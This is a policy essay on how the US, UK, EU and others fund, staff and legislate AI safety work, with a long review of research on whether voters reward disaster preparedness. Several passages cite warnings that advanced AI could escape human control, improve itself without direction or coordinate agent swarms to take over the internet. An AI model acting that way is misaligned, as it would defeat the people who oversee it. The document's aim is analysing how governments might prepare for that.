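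Evaluating AI models for security risks remained part of both offices' work after they were renamed. AISI went on testing models for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge, and President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI the job of evaluating the most capable systems for national security risks. Both governments most clearly dropped their concern about bias. But loss of control over AI fits awkwardly under security, which normally means protection against an enemy, and an office judged on national competitiveness may have little reason to focus on it.

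In 2026 the strongest warnings came from inside the industry. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of autonomous agents powerful enough to take over the internet. As Garekar reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026), Amodei wanted companies to accept outside scrutiny and slow down together. He thought one firm acting voluntarily would not be enough, and called for common safety standards among democracies and talks with authoritarian powers such as China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya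 Nadella of Microsoft indicated that they agreed.

Trump refused, telling reporters, with China in mind, "Whoever wins AI, wins." On 14 September he telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, who was speaking at a conference. Trump told the audience that the warnings were "a hoax" and that robots were not going to take over the world. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested regulation that could bankrupt them. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, suspected the companies of seeking "regulatory capture", in which established companies use rules to hold back newer rivals. He pointed out that they also faced enormous liability if their products enabled a damaging cyber-attack. He wrote that the companies could slow down without anyone's permission if their unreleased models were so frightening.

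Sacks's suspicion about motives is hard to dismiss, because the executives who supported Amodei run some of the companies that a freeze would leave in the lead. His remark about permission is weaker, because a company that slows down alone loses business to its competitors, and if they carry on, the danger to everyone else hardly falls. Amodei had asked for joint rules for this reason. A self-interested warning can also be true, and Trump's reply did little to address the technical prediction behind it.

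The argument led to a voluntary agreement. On 29 September Trump met technology executives at the White House, shortly after OpenAI cancelled the release of its newest model over safety concerns, according to Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Six AI companies signed an accord with him on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Trump had asked the industry for "tremendous self-policing". ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) noted that by early November his administration had not said how it would check the companies' compliance.

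That day Trump also signed an executive order that made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, as Compton explains in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The term usually describes machines that outperform the best human minds in nearly every field. American officials are now supposed to use it for all AI, including systems without that ability. This makes it harder to write clearly about the risk. CAISI has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, although the year's budget papers mostly use the older name. In October Trump added a "Super Intelligence Force", which Gulf News' *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI* (2026) describes as a four-member team under Jay Clayton that will coordinate the federal government's work on AI. Trump has also asked his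 science advisers for a report on the risks.

China's official language moved the other way. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that the most capable models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay doesn't commit the Chinese state to anything, but it makes it harder to claim that Chinese officials never think about the subject.

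Britain has made the most concrete diplomatic proposal. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that AI might be near a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction, and called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control. According to his office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". Countries that joined would agree on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and the use of AI for good purposes. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, a real commitment of his limited time. The compact is still a proposal, and if other governments agree to it, its value will depend on whether the independent checkers can see unreleased models.

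### What they have put into law

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first American requirements specifically for the most capable AI models. Companies had to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025.

The European Union's AI Act has proved more durable. Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU have had to document how they built them. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold, falls into this category. Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report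 serious incidents. A code of practice sets out how companies can comply, and lists loss of control among the risks to assess, alongside chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and large-scale manipulation. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU has written a speculative risk into binding law, but the Act does not specify how low the risk must be. Each developer makes the first judgement about its own model, and the Commission's staff must know enough to challenge it. Their ability to do so depends largely on whether the Commission can compete with the companies it supervises to hire people with that knowledge.

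In the United States, the states have filled some of the gap. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in September 2025. It covers catastrophic risks, defined as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The definition includes a model that evades its developer's control. Large developers must publish a plan for handling such risks, normally report critical incidents within 15 days, and protect employees who raise concerns. A violation can cost them up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and takes effect in 2027. Illinois has since enacted its own law.

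These fines are small for companies of this size, and the laws mostly produce information. That information could still be quite useful, since officials have so little of it. But in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and some members of Congress want to override many of them with a federal statute, so companies cannot be sure how long the duties will last.

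In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that let companies decide whether the government would review their new models. The same month, his administration banned two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because officials feared that users could get around their safeguards against cyber-attacks. Garekar notes that the administration had to rely on export-control law because no American law deals specifically with AI safety.

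The ban cost taxpayers almost nothing and kept two of the world's most capable models off the market. It shows that a government can act fast against a danger that has not yet done much harm, at least when the danger is a cyber-attack and officials have a particular product in mind. But the method was improvised. Congress wrote the export controls to keep sensitive technology away from foreign rivals, and they contain no test for deciding when a model is safe enough to release, so companies have no written standard to prepare for.

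Congress has discussed such standards without adopting any. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) have drafted a framework that includes rules for the most capable models and would override many state laws. In August, after an incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for a September committee session on the pending FRONTIER Act and for new language on containing models, as Kelley reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). By mid-September, according to Garekar, congressional leaders agreed that something should be done but had no firm plan.

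ABC News reports that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes new cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national safety standards. For advanced AI, by contrast, the federal government has a small testing body that cannot set binding standards and has stopped publishing its findings.

Britain has a much stronger testing body but even less AI law. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but the government has not yet passed a bill. AISI can test models because developers let it. A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI law in September 2026, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first. Negotiating the Manchester Compact could easily take longer than passing a bill, and a developer could stop cooperating in the meantime without breaking British law.

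### What they have spent

The government funding figures are hard to add up because some are yearly budgets, some cover several years and some are only proposals.

| Date | Recipient or purpose | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | UK taskforce that became AISI | £100 million | Start-up funding |
| March 2024 | US AI Safety Institute, fiscal 2024 | Up to $10 million | Appropriated |
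| 2024 | Safeguarded AI, a UK research programme | £59 million | Funded over several years |
| April 2024 | Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | Budgeted over five years |
| 2025 | Outside technical help for the EU's AI Office | About €9 million | Put out to tender |
| Late 2025 | Australian AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million | Announced |
| January 2026 | CAISI, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | Appropriated |
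| 2026 | AISI, yearly budget | About $80 million | Current level |
| 2026 | CAISI, fiscal 2027 | $28 million | President's request |
| June 2026 | CAISI, each year from 2027 to 2032 | $20 million | Approved by a House committee |
| June 2026 | CAISI, each year | $100 million | Amendment withdrawn |
| October 2026 | AISI, additional money | £120 million ($161 million) | Announced with the UK budget |
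| October 2026 | UK AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Announced with the UK budget |

CAISI's $10 million allowance for 2026 is the same as its predecessor's in 2024, although the models it has to test are far more capable. Congress told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, including CAISI's $10 million, according to Federal Budget IQ, which tracks federal spending. The rest may help with safety indirectly, since better ways of measuring what AI systems can do are useful to anyone who tests them.

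ABC News puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of AISI's, which implies roughly $80 million a year for the British institute. Britain has about a fifth of America's population, so its government spends around $1.15 per person on AISI, nearly 40 times what the US government spends per person on CAISI. *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that the British government announced the extra £120 million on 23 October 2026, together with the biosecurity laboratory, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats. The new money will widen the gap, since even if AISI had to spread it over four years, the £30 million a year would be about four times CAISI's whole budget.

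In June the US House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Obernolte that would establish CAISI in law and authorise $20 million a year, though Congress would have to provide the money separately. Obernolte himself called the figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). He then withdrew the amendment, admitting that nobody could yet say exactly how much CAISI needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a larger sum but did not want to endanger the bill. Obernolte also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on the number of technical experts CAISI could hire.

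This was an odd reason to settle on $20 million for the time being. If nobody knows the right amount, the lower figure is just as uncertain as a higher one. But a committee can defend a small number more easily, because few voters will ever blame it for not giving more money to a little-known office.

The Trump administration has also asked for more money. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) presents its request to raise CAISI's funding from $11.0 million, slightly above Congress's figure, to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027. CAISI would use the money to test models for cyber, chemical and biological threats and to study the most advanced Chinese systems. But the first purpose listed is to speed up innovation and secure America's dominance in the market. The request doesn't show how much of the $17 million increase would go towards preventing a catastrophe.

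That increase is part of a budget that would cut almost everything else at NIST, reducing the agency's total funding from $1,847 million to $854 million. House appropriators would allow $1,300 million, but they would cut the laboratory programmes, which include CAISI, from $844 million in 2026 to $725 million. A larger CAISI would therefore have to take money from other laboratory work. In the same budget request, NIST seeks $7.7 million for heating and air conditioning repairs and $5.5 million for lift repairs, which together exceed CAISI's current funding.

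Congress had not passed a full budget when fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October, and the government has since run on a stopgap law, which normally holds agencies near their previous funding level. In November the Senate's appropriators released their version of the bill that funds NIST. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts the bill's total for commerce, justice and science at $81.06 billion. The stopgap expires on 11 December 2026, and negotiators still have to agree on final amounts, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

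CAISI has lacked stable leadership as well as money. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, according to ABC News. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since run the centre as acting director. Other staff have also left. In August members of Congress began asking why CAISI no longer published its reports on how safely AI systems performed. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Some critics fear political appointees will soften the findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Outsiders won't be able to tell who is right if the reports stay secret.

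Staff numbers are higher elsewhere. AISI has said it employs more than 100 technical specialists. The European Commission has said its AI Office has more than 125 staff, though these include lawyers and policy staff, and the office also promotes AI in Europe. Neither number is large for a body that must keep up with several of the world's richest companies.

### How small are these sums?

Jones thinks spending 1 per cent of GDP on safety could often be justified. That is more than $310 billion a year, about 31,000 times CAISI's budget. The comparison is not very informative, because his model probably underestimates the cost of safety and no one has a list of projects on which to spend that much.

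At $10 million a life, the $17 million increase that the administration wants for CAISI would be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by one in 200 million. No one knows whether better testing would achieve even that. But to think the increase worthwhile, someone who puts the risk near 1 per cent would need to believe only that the money would reduce that risk by one part in two million.

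Washington also spends far more on things that resemble AI safety in some way. Chevalier's estimate for asteroid defence works out at about $300 million a year, or 30 times CAISI's budget. Some of that difference reflects the price of spacecraft and telescopes, whereas a testing centre mainly needs salaries and computers. The administration has also pledged $5 billion to promote the use of AI in government-backed science (Kovac, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, 2026). That is a different kind of work from CAISI's, which is to check whether AI is dangerous, but the pledge is about 500 times CAISI's budget.

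Private donors can now match government funding. The alignment group Resolution, which works on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, received a single grant of $160 million, equal to 16 years of CAISI's current budget and almost exactly what Britain has just promised AISI. But donors cannot replace the state, because a charity cannot force a company to hand over a model for testing or ban one from sale, and it may know less than an intelligence agency about what a hostile group is planning.

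All these comparisons leave out some government work. Intelligence and defence agencies may study AI threats in secret, and America's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge since 2024, with money that does not appear in CAISI's budget. Secret spending could not bring the country anywhere near Jones's figure. The United States spends roughly $100 billion a year on all its intelligence agencies, so even if they worked only on AI safety, the total would be less than a third of 1 per cent of GDP. But a thousandth of that budget would be $100 million, ten times what CAISI gets, so the public record could badly understate how much the government does.

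Public budgets also leave out what companies spend to comply with the law. If the EU's rules led ten developers to each spend an extra $20 million a year on testing and security, the $200 million total would be more than AISI and CAISI spend together, and the cost to European taxpayers would be little more than the salaries of the officials who check the results. Only the extra spending should count, since most large developers already did some testing before the law required it. No public accounts separate the extra spending from what companies would have spent anyway, and companies have a reason to describe as much of their ordinary engineering as possible as safety work.

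The published figures can also overstate what governments spend on long-term AI risks. AISI works on fraud and child abuse as well as catastrophic risks, and CAISI is supposed to promote American products while it tests them. Fighting crime and promoting domestic products are worthwhile tasks for a government, but money spent on them does little to prevent a loss of control of AI.

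## Do voters punish governments that prepare for disasters?

Voters don't seem to punish governments for preparing for disasters, but they seldom reward them for it either. In American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, spending on disaster relief won votes, but spending on preparedness did not. Yet most Americans choose prevention over relief when researchers ask which they prefer. Both results can be true if voters rarely hear what a government has done to prepare. AI poses a further difficulty because nobody has lived through an AI disaster.

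### Relief wins votes

Much of the pessimism about voters comes from one study of American counties. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined data on presidential votes, federal disaster spending, and the damage that storms, floods, fires and earthquakes did to property and crops. They counted spending on the aftermath, such as compensating farmers for lost harvests, as relief. Preparedness included flood defences, firefighter training and earthquake planning. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, in 2008 prices.

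Healy and Malhotra looked at how each county's vote for the president's party changed as spending there changed, after adjusting for the national swing and the damage the county had suffered. Comparing one county with another would mislead, because Florida has more hurricanes than Ohio and also votes differently.

Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded disaster relief but not preparedness, and concluded that "voters seem interested only in the cure". When relief rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points in that county, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness had no detectable effect. The estimate was slightly negative, but too close to zero to count as a punishment.

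Their own results suggest a narrower conclusion, that voters may prefer cheques to public works, whether the works come before or after a disaster. Payments to individuals won votes, but money spent on whole communities, such as grants for clearing debris, did not. Only 0.4 per cent of preparedness spending went to individuals.

Voters also had very little preparedness to notice. In the three years before the 2004 election, the government spent $68.18 per person on relief and 53 cents on preparedness, not counting fire department grants that mostly concerned terrorism.

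Healy and Malhotra checked several other explanations. Voters ignored even projects that began and ended within a single presidential term, so confusion over which president deserved the credit was probably not the cause. Voters rewarded large projects no more than small ones. Counting only the final year's spending gave much the same results as counting three years, so forgetfulness is also an unlikely cause. But they had no measure of news coverage, so they could not test whether voters had heard of the projects.

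Other researchers agree that relief gets far more money than preparedness, but their estimates of the ratio differ. Healy and Malhotra's averages give a ratio of about 16 to 1. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, put it at about 30 to 1, using the same federal records up to 2010, which include the huge relief spending after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, put it between 2 to 1 and 15 to 1. The ratio depends heavily on what counts as preparedness. For the 2004 election period, Healy and Malhotra's figures imply a ratio of 19 to 1 with the fire department grants and 129 to 1 without them.

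### How a dollar of preparedness becomes fifteen

A lack of votes for preparedness would matter little if preparedness did little good. Healy and Malhotra estimated its value by checking whether counties that had received more of it later suffered less damage. They found that 1 per cent more preparedness spending over two election periods reduced damage in the next period by 0.105 per cent. The rest is arithmetic:

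- Damage averaged $47.0 billion per period, so 0.105 per cent of it is about $49.4 million.
- Preparedness spending over two periods averaged $670 million, so 1 per cent of it is $6.7 million.
- Dividing one by the other gives $7.37 of avoided damage per dollar in a single period.
- A flood wall goes on working after that, but it wears out, and the money could have earned interest elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra assumed 6 per cent wear and 4 per cent interest a year, which together shrink the benefit by about a third from each four-year term to the next. Adding up $5.00, $3.39, $2.30 and so on gives about $15.

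The figure is imprecise. The margin of error on the 0.105 per cent alone would allow anything from about $3 to $27. It is also an average over past projects, and if officials chose the most urgent ones first, the next dollar will buy less. But it counts only property and crops, so any lives saved would add to the benefit. Later writers quote similar numbers. *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a brief from the climate policy group 2035 Initiative, gives a range of $4 to $15.

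Preparedness would be a good investment even at the low end of these ranges. If the $15 estimate is right, spending one more dollar per American, or $291 million in total, would have produced a net gain of about $4 billion. AI safety has no record of past damage from which to calculate a similar figure.

### What voters say they want

Healy and Malhotra studied how people voted, and voters can't reward a policy they have never heard of. Gilens and colleagues instead asked people for their opinions. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023, after worry about Covid-19 had faded. They recruited people to fill quotas rather than at random. When people in the 2021 survey had to choose, 69 per cent wanted the government to prioritise prevention over relief and 20 per cent wanted the opposite.

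People often tell pollsters they support things that sound sensible, so the researchers tested how firm the preference was. Before mentioning prevention, they asked people to write what they thought about disaster spending. Thirty per cent brought up prevention, nearly as many as the 33 per cent who mentioned relief. Later, everyone read nine reasons to prioritise prevention and ten to prioritise relief. Afterwards, average support was still 17 points higher for prevention than for relief on a 100-point scale.

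The survey also described an imaginary governor seeking re-election who had raised taxes and cut other programmes, in one version to pay for disaster prevention and in another to pay for relief. Spending more on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. It increased the share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief.

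*Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), a summary from Short's university, Georgia Tech, goes too far when it says that Americans act on these opinions by voting for candidates who prioritise prevention. The survey described a hypothetical governor and told every respondent exactly what he or she had done, which real campaigns rarely manage to do for voters.

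Ballot measures are better evidence because people cast real votes on the specific question. Gilens and colleagues found 12 state measures between 1990 and 2022 that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. Legislatures had put eleven of these to voters at general elections, and nine (82 per cent) passed, compared with 75 per cent of all such proposals on all subjects. With so few measures the difference means little, but voters clearly didn't single out prevention for rejection. In 2006, 64 per cent of Californians backed a $4.1 billion bond for flood defences. Support reached 67 per cent in Los Angeles County, although most of the money would be spent elsewhere. The memory of Katrina probably helped, since the bond's supporters cited it in their ballot argument.

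Support for spending more on prevention is weaker among Trump voters, Republicans, and people who distrust government or experts. Only about half of each group want to spend more, though strong majorities would put prevention before relief. Support for higher prevention spending also fell by 6.6 points between the two surveys.

Bechtel and Mannino draw a gloomier conclusion from fairly similar evidence. They asked 2,618 Americans how they would divide $100 million between preparedness and relief, and the median person gave 48 per cent to preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino stress that this is significantly below half. Gilens and colleagues reply that it is far above the share the government spends on preparedness. Their argument is stronger, since preparedness would get only a third of the money even if the government spent just twice as much on relief. But the question fixed the budget, so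 the answers don't show whether people would pay more tax to raise the money.

Bechtel and Mannino also told some participants that better preparation could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. This raised the average amount for preparedness by only about $5 million, from $44 million. Republicans and Democrats reacted similarly. Voters' ignorance of the benefits therefore seems to explain some of their reluctance to spend on preparedness, though such a large claimed saving might have been expected to have more effect.

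The clearest sign that voters punish preparation comes from environmental regulation. Climate Advocacy Lab's *Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability* describes research finding that members of Congress became more likely to support such regulation after a hurricane struck their districts, and that those who did tended to lose votes at the next election. Most of them held safe seats, which fits Jacobs's view that electoral risk is one of the hurdles to long-term policy. Climate policy divides the American parties much more than flood walls do, so voters may have been reacting more to climate policy than to prevention.

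### What politicians think voters want

Politicians could be missing an opportunity if most people favour prevention. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor surveyed American state legislators and the public for *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (2022). They found the public equally interested in preparedness and relief. The legislators were open to spending more on preparedness, but admitted that they responded less to attentive voters on preparedness than on relief. According to the 2035 Initiative's brief on the study, legislators typically think the public cares more about relief.

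Gilens and colleagues suggest that officials who underestimate the demand for prevention may not bother to publicise their work on it. Voters then never learn of that work, and the next election seems to confirm the officials' belief that prevention wins no votes.

Gilens and colleagues cite a study of local politicians in Canada, which found that those who thought voters looked beyond the short term were more willing to back long-term investments. But their support for these investments could have shaped their beliefs about voters, since a politician who already likes an expensive long-term project has a reason to believe voters will too.

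Legislators who pay more attention to voters' views on disaster relief than on preparedness may be reading the public correctly. After a flood, people who have lost their homes want help urgently and may decide their vote on whether they get it. The much larger number who would have liked a better flood wall may care only a little. A poll counts all these people equally, but a politician worried about re-election has to consider which of them would switch their vote over the issue.

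### Why prevention earns so few votes

A flood wall that works leaves no flood damage for television crews to film. Healy and Malhotra point out that voters can't see how bad a disaster would have been without preparation, whereas anyone who receives a relief cheque knows exactly what it is worth. Journalists also tend to report the damage a disaster is doing rather than the preparations made before it.

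One American programme suggests that voters can reward prevention when it is visible. In the late 1990s, the Federal Emergency Management Agency's Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and community leaders in running the programme. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the change in vote share for the governing Democrats was 1.9 percentage points more favourable in those counties than elsewhere. However, the agency chose the communities, so they may have differed from other places in ways that also affected their votes.

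Voters who do hear about a long-term policy may doubt that it will deliver. *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2012) reports a 2008 survey experiment that described a plan to modestly raise taxes and trim public pensions now to avoid larger tax rises and cuts later. Some people read that without the plan a crisis would come in five years, and others read that it would come in 40. Support was nearly 20 per cent higher in the five-year version, according to *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2013).

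Jacobs and Matthews found little sign that impatience was the explanation. The delay mattered only to people with little trust in government, and it mattered less when the researchers assured people that the reform was a "simple matter of bookkeeping". People seemed to worry that the forecasts would prove wrong or that a later government would spend the money on something else. In *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context* (2017), Jacobs and Matthews therefore argue that support for a public investment depends partly on whether the institutions in charge seem likely to keep the promise.

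British evidence also suggests that voters can value benefits far in the future. Barnfield (2024), in *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, asked 2,405 people in the United Kingdom to choose between pairs of imaginary policies that would save lives. They preferred to save lives sooner. Those aged 55 and over, for example, were 19 percentage points less likely to choose a policy if its benefits came after 50 years instead of 10. But the number of lives saved mattered more than the date, and support did not drop further just because the benefits would come after a person's own death.

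This is less reassuring for AI than it sounds, because Barnfield's participants were told how many lives each policy was expected to save and had no reason to dispute the number. A minister who wants money for research on controlling advanced AI can't give such a number.

### Would voters reward work on AI risk?

Polls show that Americans are uneasy about AI and want the government to regulate it. The Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) found that 50 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, and 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. In *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025), by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80 per cent wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development.

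It is unclear from these answers how many people had a catastrophe in mind, since someone who worries about AI may be thinking of fake videos or a lost job. The answers also aren't evidence that anyone would change their vote. When Gallup asked Americans during 2025 to name the country's most important problem in their own words, the most common answers were the government, immigration and the economy, and very few people named AI. A politician can safely ignore what four in five voters want if nearly all of them choose between candidates for other reasons.

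On 3 November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs. The count is CNBC's, reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained of utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

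The results show that voters will oppose AI companies when the burden falls on their own town, but provide little evidence about whether they would do so over catastrophic risk. A government could satisfy most of these voters by making the companies pay for their own electricity and water, without testing any models. The votes also took place where opponents had already organised, so they are a poor sample of the country.

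Election results for candidates who talk about catastrophic risk are hard to interpret. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, ran for Congress in 2026 and made AI regulation one of his main themes. He faced a crowded Democratic primary in Manhattan and opposition from a campaign fund backed by the AI industry. Voters also had his rivals, his record on other subjects and a great deal of advertising to consider, so neither a win nor a loss would be strong evidence of what they thought about AI catastrophe. Ballot measures on AI safety would be more informative, because voters would be judging a policy rather than a candidate.

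The research on natural disasters is only a rough guide to how voters would treat preparation for AI risks. Everyone in those surveys knew that floods and epidemics happen, and the question was when to pay for them. Many people doubt that humans will ever lose control of AI. The surveys also compared prevention with relief, and prevention is easy to prefer when it costs less. Work on preventing extinction has to compete with hospitals, tax cuts and whatever benefits faster AI might bring.

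Bechtel and Mannino found that people who had lived through a disaster were no more willing to pay for preparedness than people who had not. This is encouraging if it means that voters don't need personal experience of a danger to take it seriously. But the study covered only dangers that all of the participants knew to be real. Even Americans who have never been in a hurricane have watched many on television.

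Military spending is perhaps a closer comparison. Gilens and colleagues note that it too prepares for uncertain threats and protects the whole country rather than particular people, and the public strongly supports it. Voters can therefore support protection against something that may never happen, but they know from history what a war is and can usually name the likely enemy.

Party loyalty could also affect how voters respond. Gilens and colleagues found support for disaster prevention on both sides of politics, but they treat climate change as a special case because it is so polarised. AI risk could become similarly polarised now that Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax. A Republican who backed strict AI rules might then face the kind of penalty that followed votes for environmental regulation.

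That danger applies much more to strict rules than to the small budgets now in dispute. CAISI costs each American about 3 cents a year, and Obernolte's $100 million would have cost only about 29 cents. In Healy and Malhotra's data, the government spent around 70 cents per person a year on disaster preparedness, and the president's party suffered no detectable loss of votes. Fear of voters is therefore a weak excuse for keeping a testing centre small. It better explains why governments avoid measures that people would notice, such as a tax that made AI services more expensive or a long delay to a product they wanted.

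## Why do present problems come first inside government?

Much of the resistance to a modest AI safety budget must come from inside government, because voters would probably tolerate one. Suppose a British official asks for £20 million a year to plan how the country would contain an AI system that had escaped its developer. According to the House of Lords Library, the government has already commissioned the research organisation RAND to study such emergencies. In July 2025 RAND recommended a shared definition of loss of control, criteria for detecting it, and possibly a duty on companies to report it. The official's request would still compete with hospitals, prisons and flood defences, and the way government works would put it at a disadvantage whatever its merits.

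### Finding a minister and a department

The official first needs a minister's time. In July 2026 three former insiders told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee how hard it is to get ministers to prepare for emergencies of any kind (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). Their answers reflect personal experience and hardly touch on AI. Ed de Minckwitz, a former chief of staff to the deputy prime minister, said that resilience is often the "poor relation to immediate crisis response". He wanted a named minister with enough time to answer for it.

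Paddy McGuinness, deputy national security adviser from 2014 to 2018, doubted that a junior minister could achieve much without senior backing. In his old job, he could call a meeting that people had to attend, speak to the Treasury about a department's money, and get the prime minister to reprimand a Cabinet minister. The last two work only if someone more powerful cares about the subject.

British departments hold the legal powers and the money, so one department leads on each risk. Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, accepted this arrangement for lack of a better one. But she recalled MI5, the domestic security service, warning a prime minister that terrorism was likely to increase. Nothing happened, she said, partly because government had no easy machinery for dealing with it.

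MI5 has since raised a milder alarm about AI. In October 2025 its head, Ken McCallum, spoke of autonomous systems that might one day evade human control, and said it would be "reckless" to ignore AI's potential for harm. This time the science department owns the problem. It houses AISI, and in 2023 it set up a Central AI Risk Function to coordinate work on AI dangers, including loss of control. However, an escaped system might attack power stations, banks or hospitals, which other departments oversee, and de Minckwitz described departments that stop worrying about a risk once another department owns it. The science department also has to promote technology, so the containment plan would compete with that work for the same ministers' attention.

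Politicians may also feel unready to judge such a plan. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,028 local elected officials, about half of them questioned in spring 2022 and the rest a year later. Many felt they knew too little to make decisions about AI and didn't expect to make any in the next few years. Support for regulating AI rose between the two surveys, most of all among Republicans. ChatGPT came out in between, which suggests that officials noticed AI once they could use it, though the researchers can't rule out other causes. Town and county officials would never fund a containment team, so the survey is only indirect evidence about national governments.

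### What a risk register can hold

The official could strengthen the request by pointing to the National Risk Register, the public list of emergencies Britain prepares for. The July 2026 edition has 95 entries, and the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains how officials score them. For each risk, they write a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version after excluding "highly unlikely extremes". They then rate its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. They estimate likelihood over the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, but over two years for malicious acts such as cyber-attacks, because those threats change faster.

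These rules leave room for improbable events. A 1 per cent chance of catastrophe spread evenly over ten years is about 0.5 per cent over five years, or about 0.25 per cent if spread over twenty. Both figures fall in the second-lowest band, 0.2 to 1 per cent. Officials also rate events that have no exact precedent, giving a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen a 5 to 25 per cent chance within five years. But they can reason from earlier pandemics, just as they used the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal to revise their entry on a national power failure. They have no comparable case for a loss of control over advanced AI.

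The scoring works against the containment plan in less obvious ways. A danger that experts expect to begin in six years gets the lowest likelihood score today, even if the safeguard takes six years to build. Officials could discard human extinction as a highly unlikely extreme before anyone had estimated its probability. The impact scale stops at 5, the score officials already give to a failure of the water supply, so extinction could score no higher. An economist valuing lives would treat the two as vastly different.

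The guide classes AI as a chronic risk, meaning a continuous problem that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life, as climate change does. That description fits job losses and disinformation, but not loss of control, because an AI system could escape within hours. The guide also notes that AI makes cyber-attacks easier, but its list of the most significant risks does not include loss of control.

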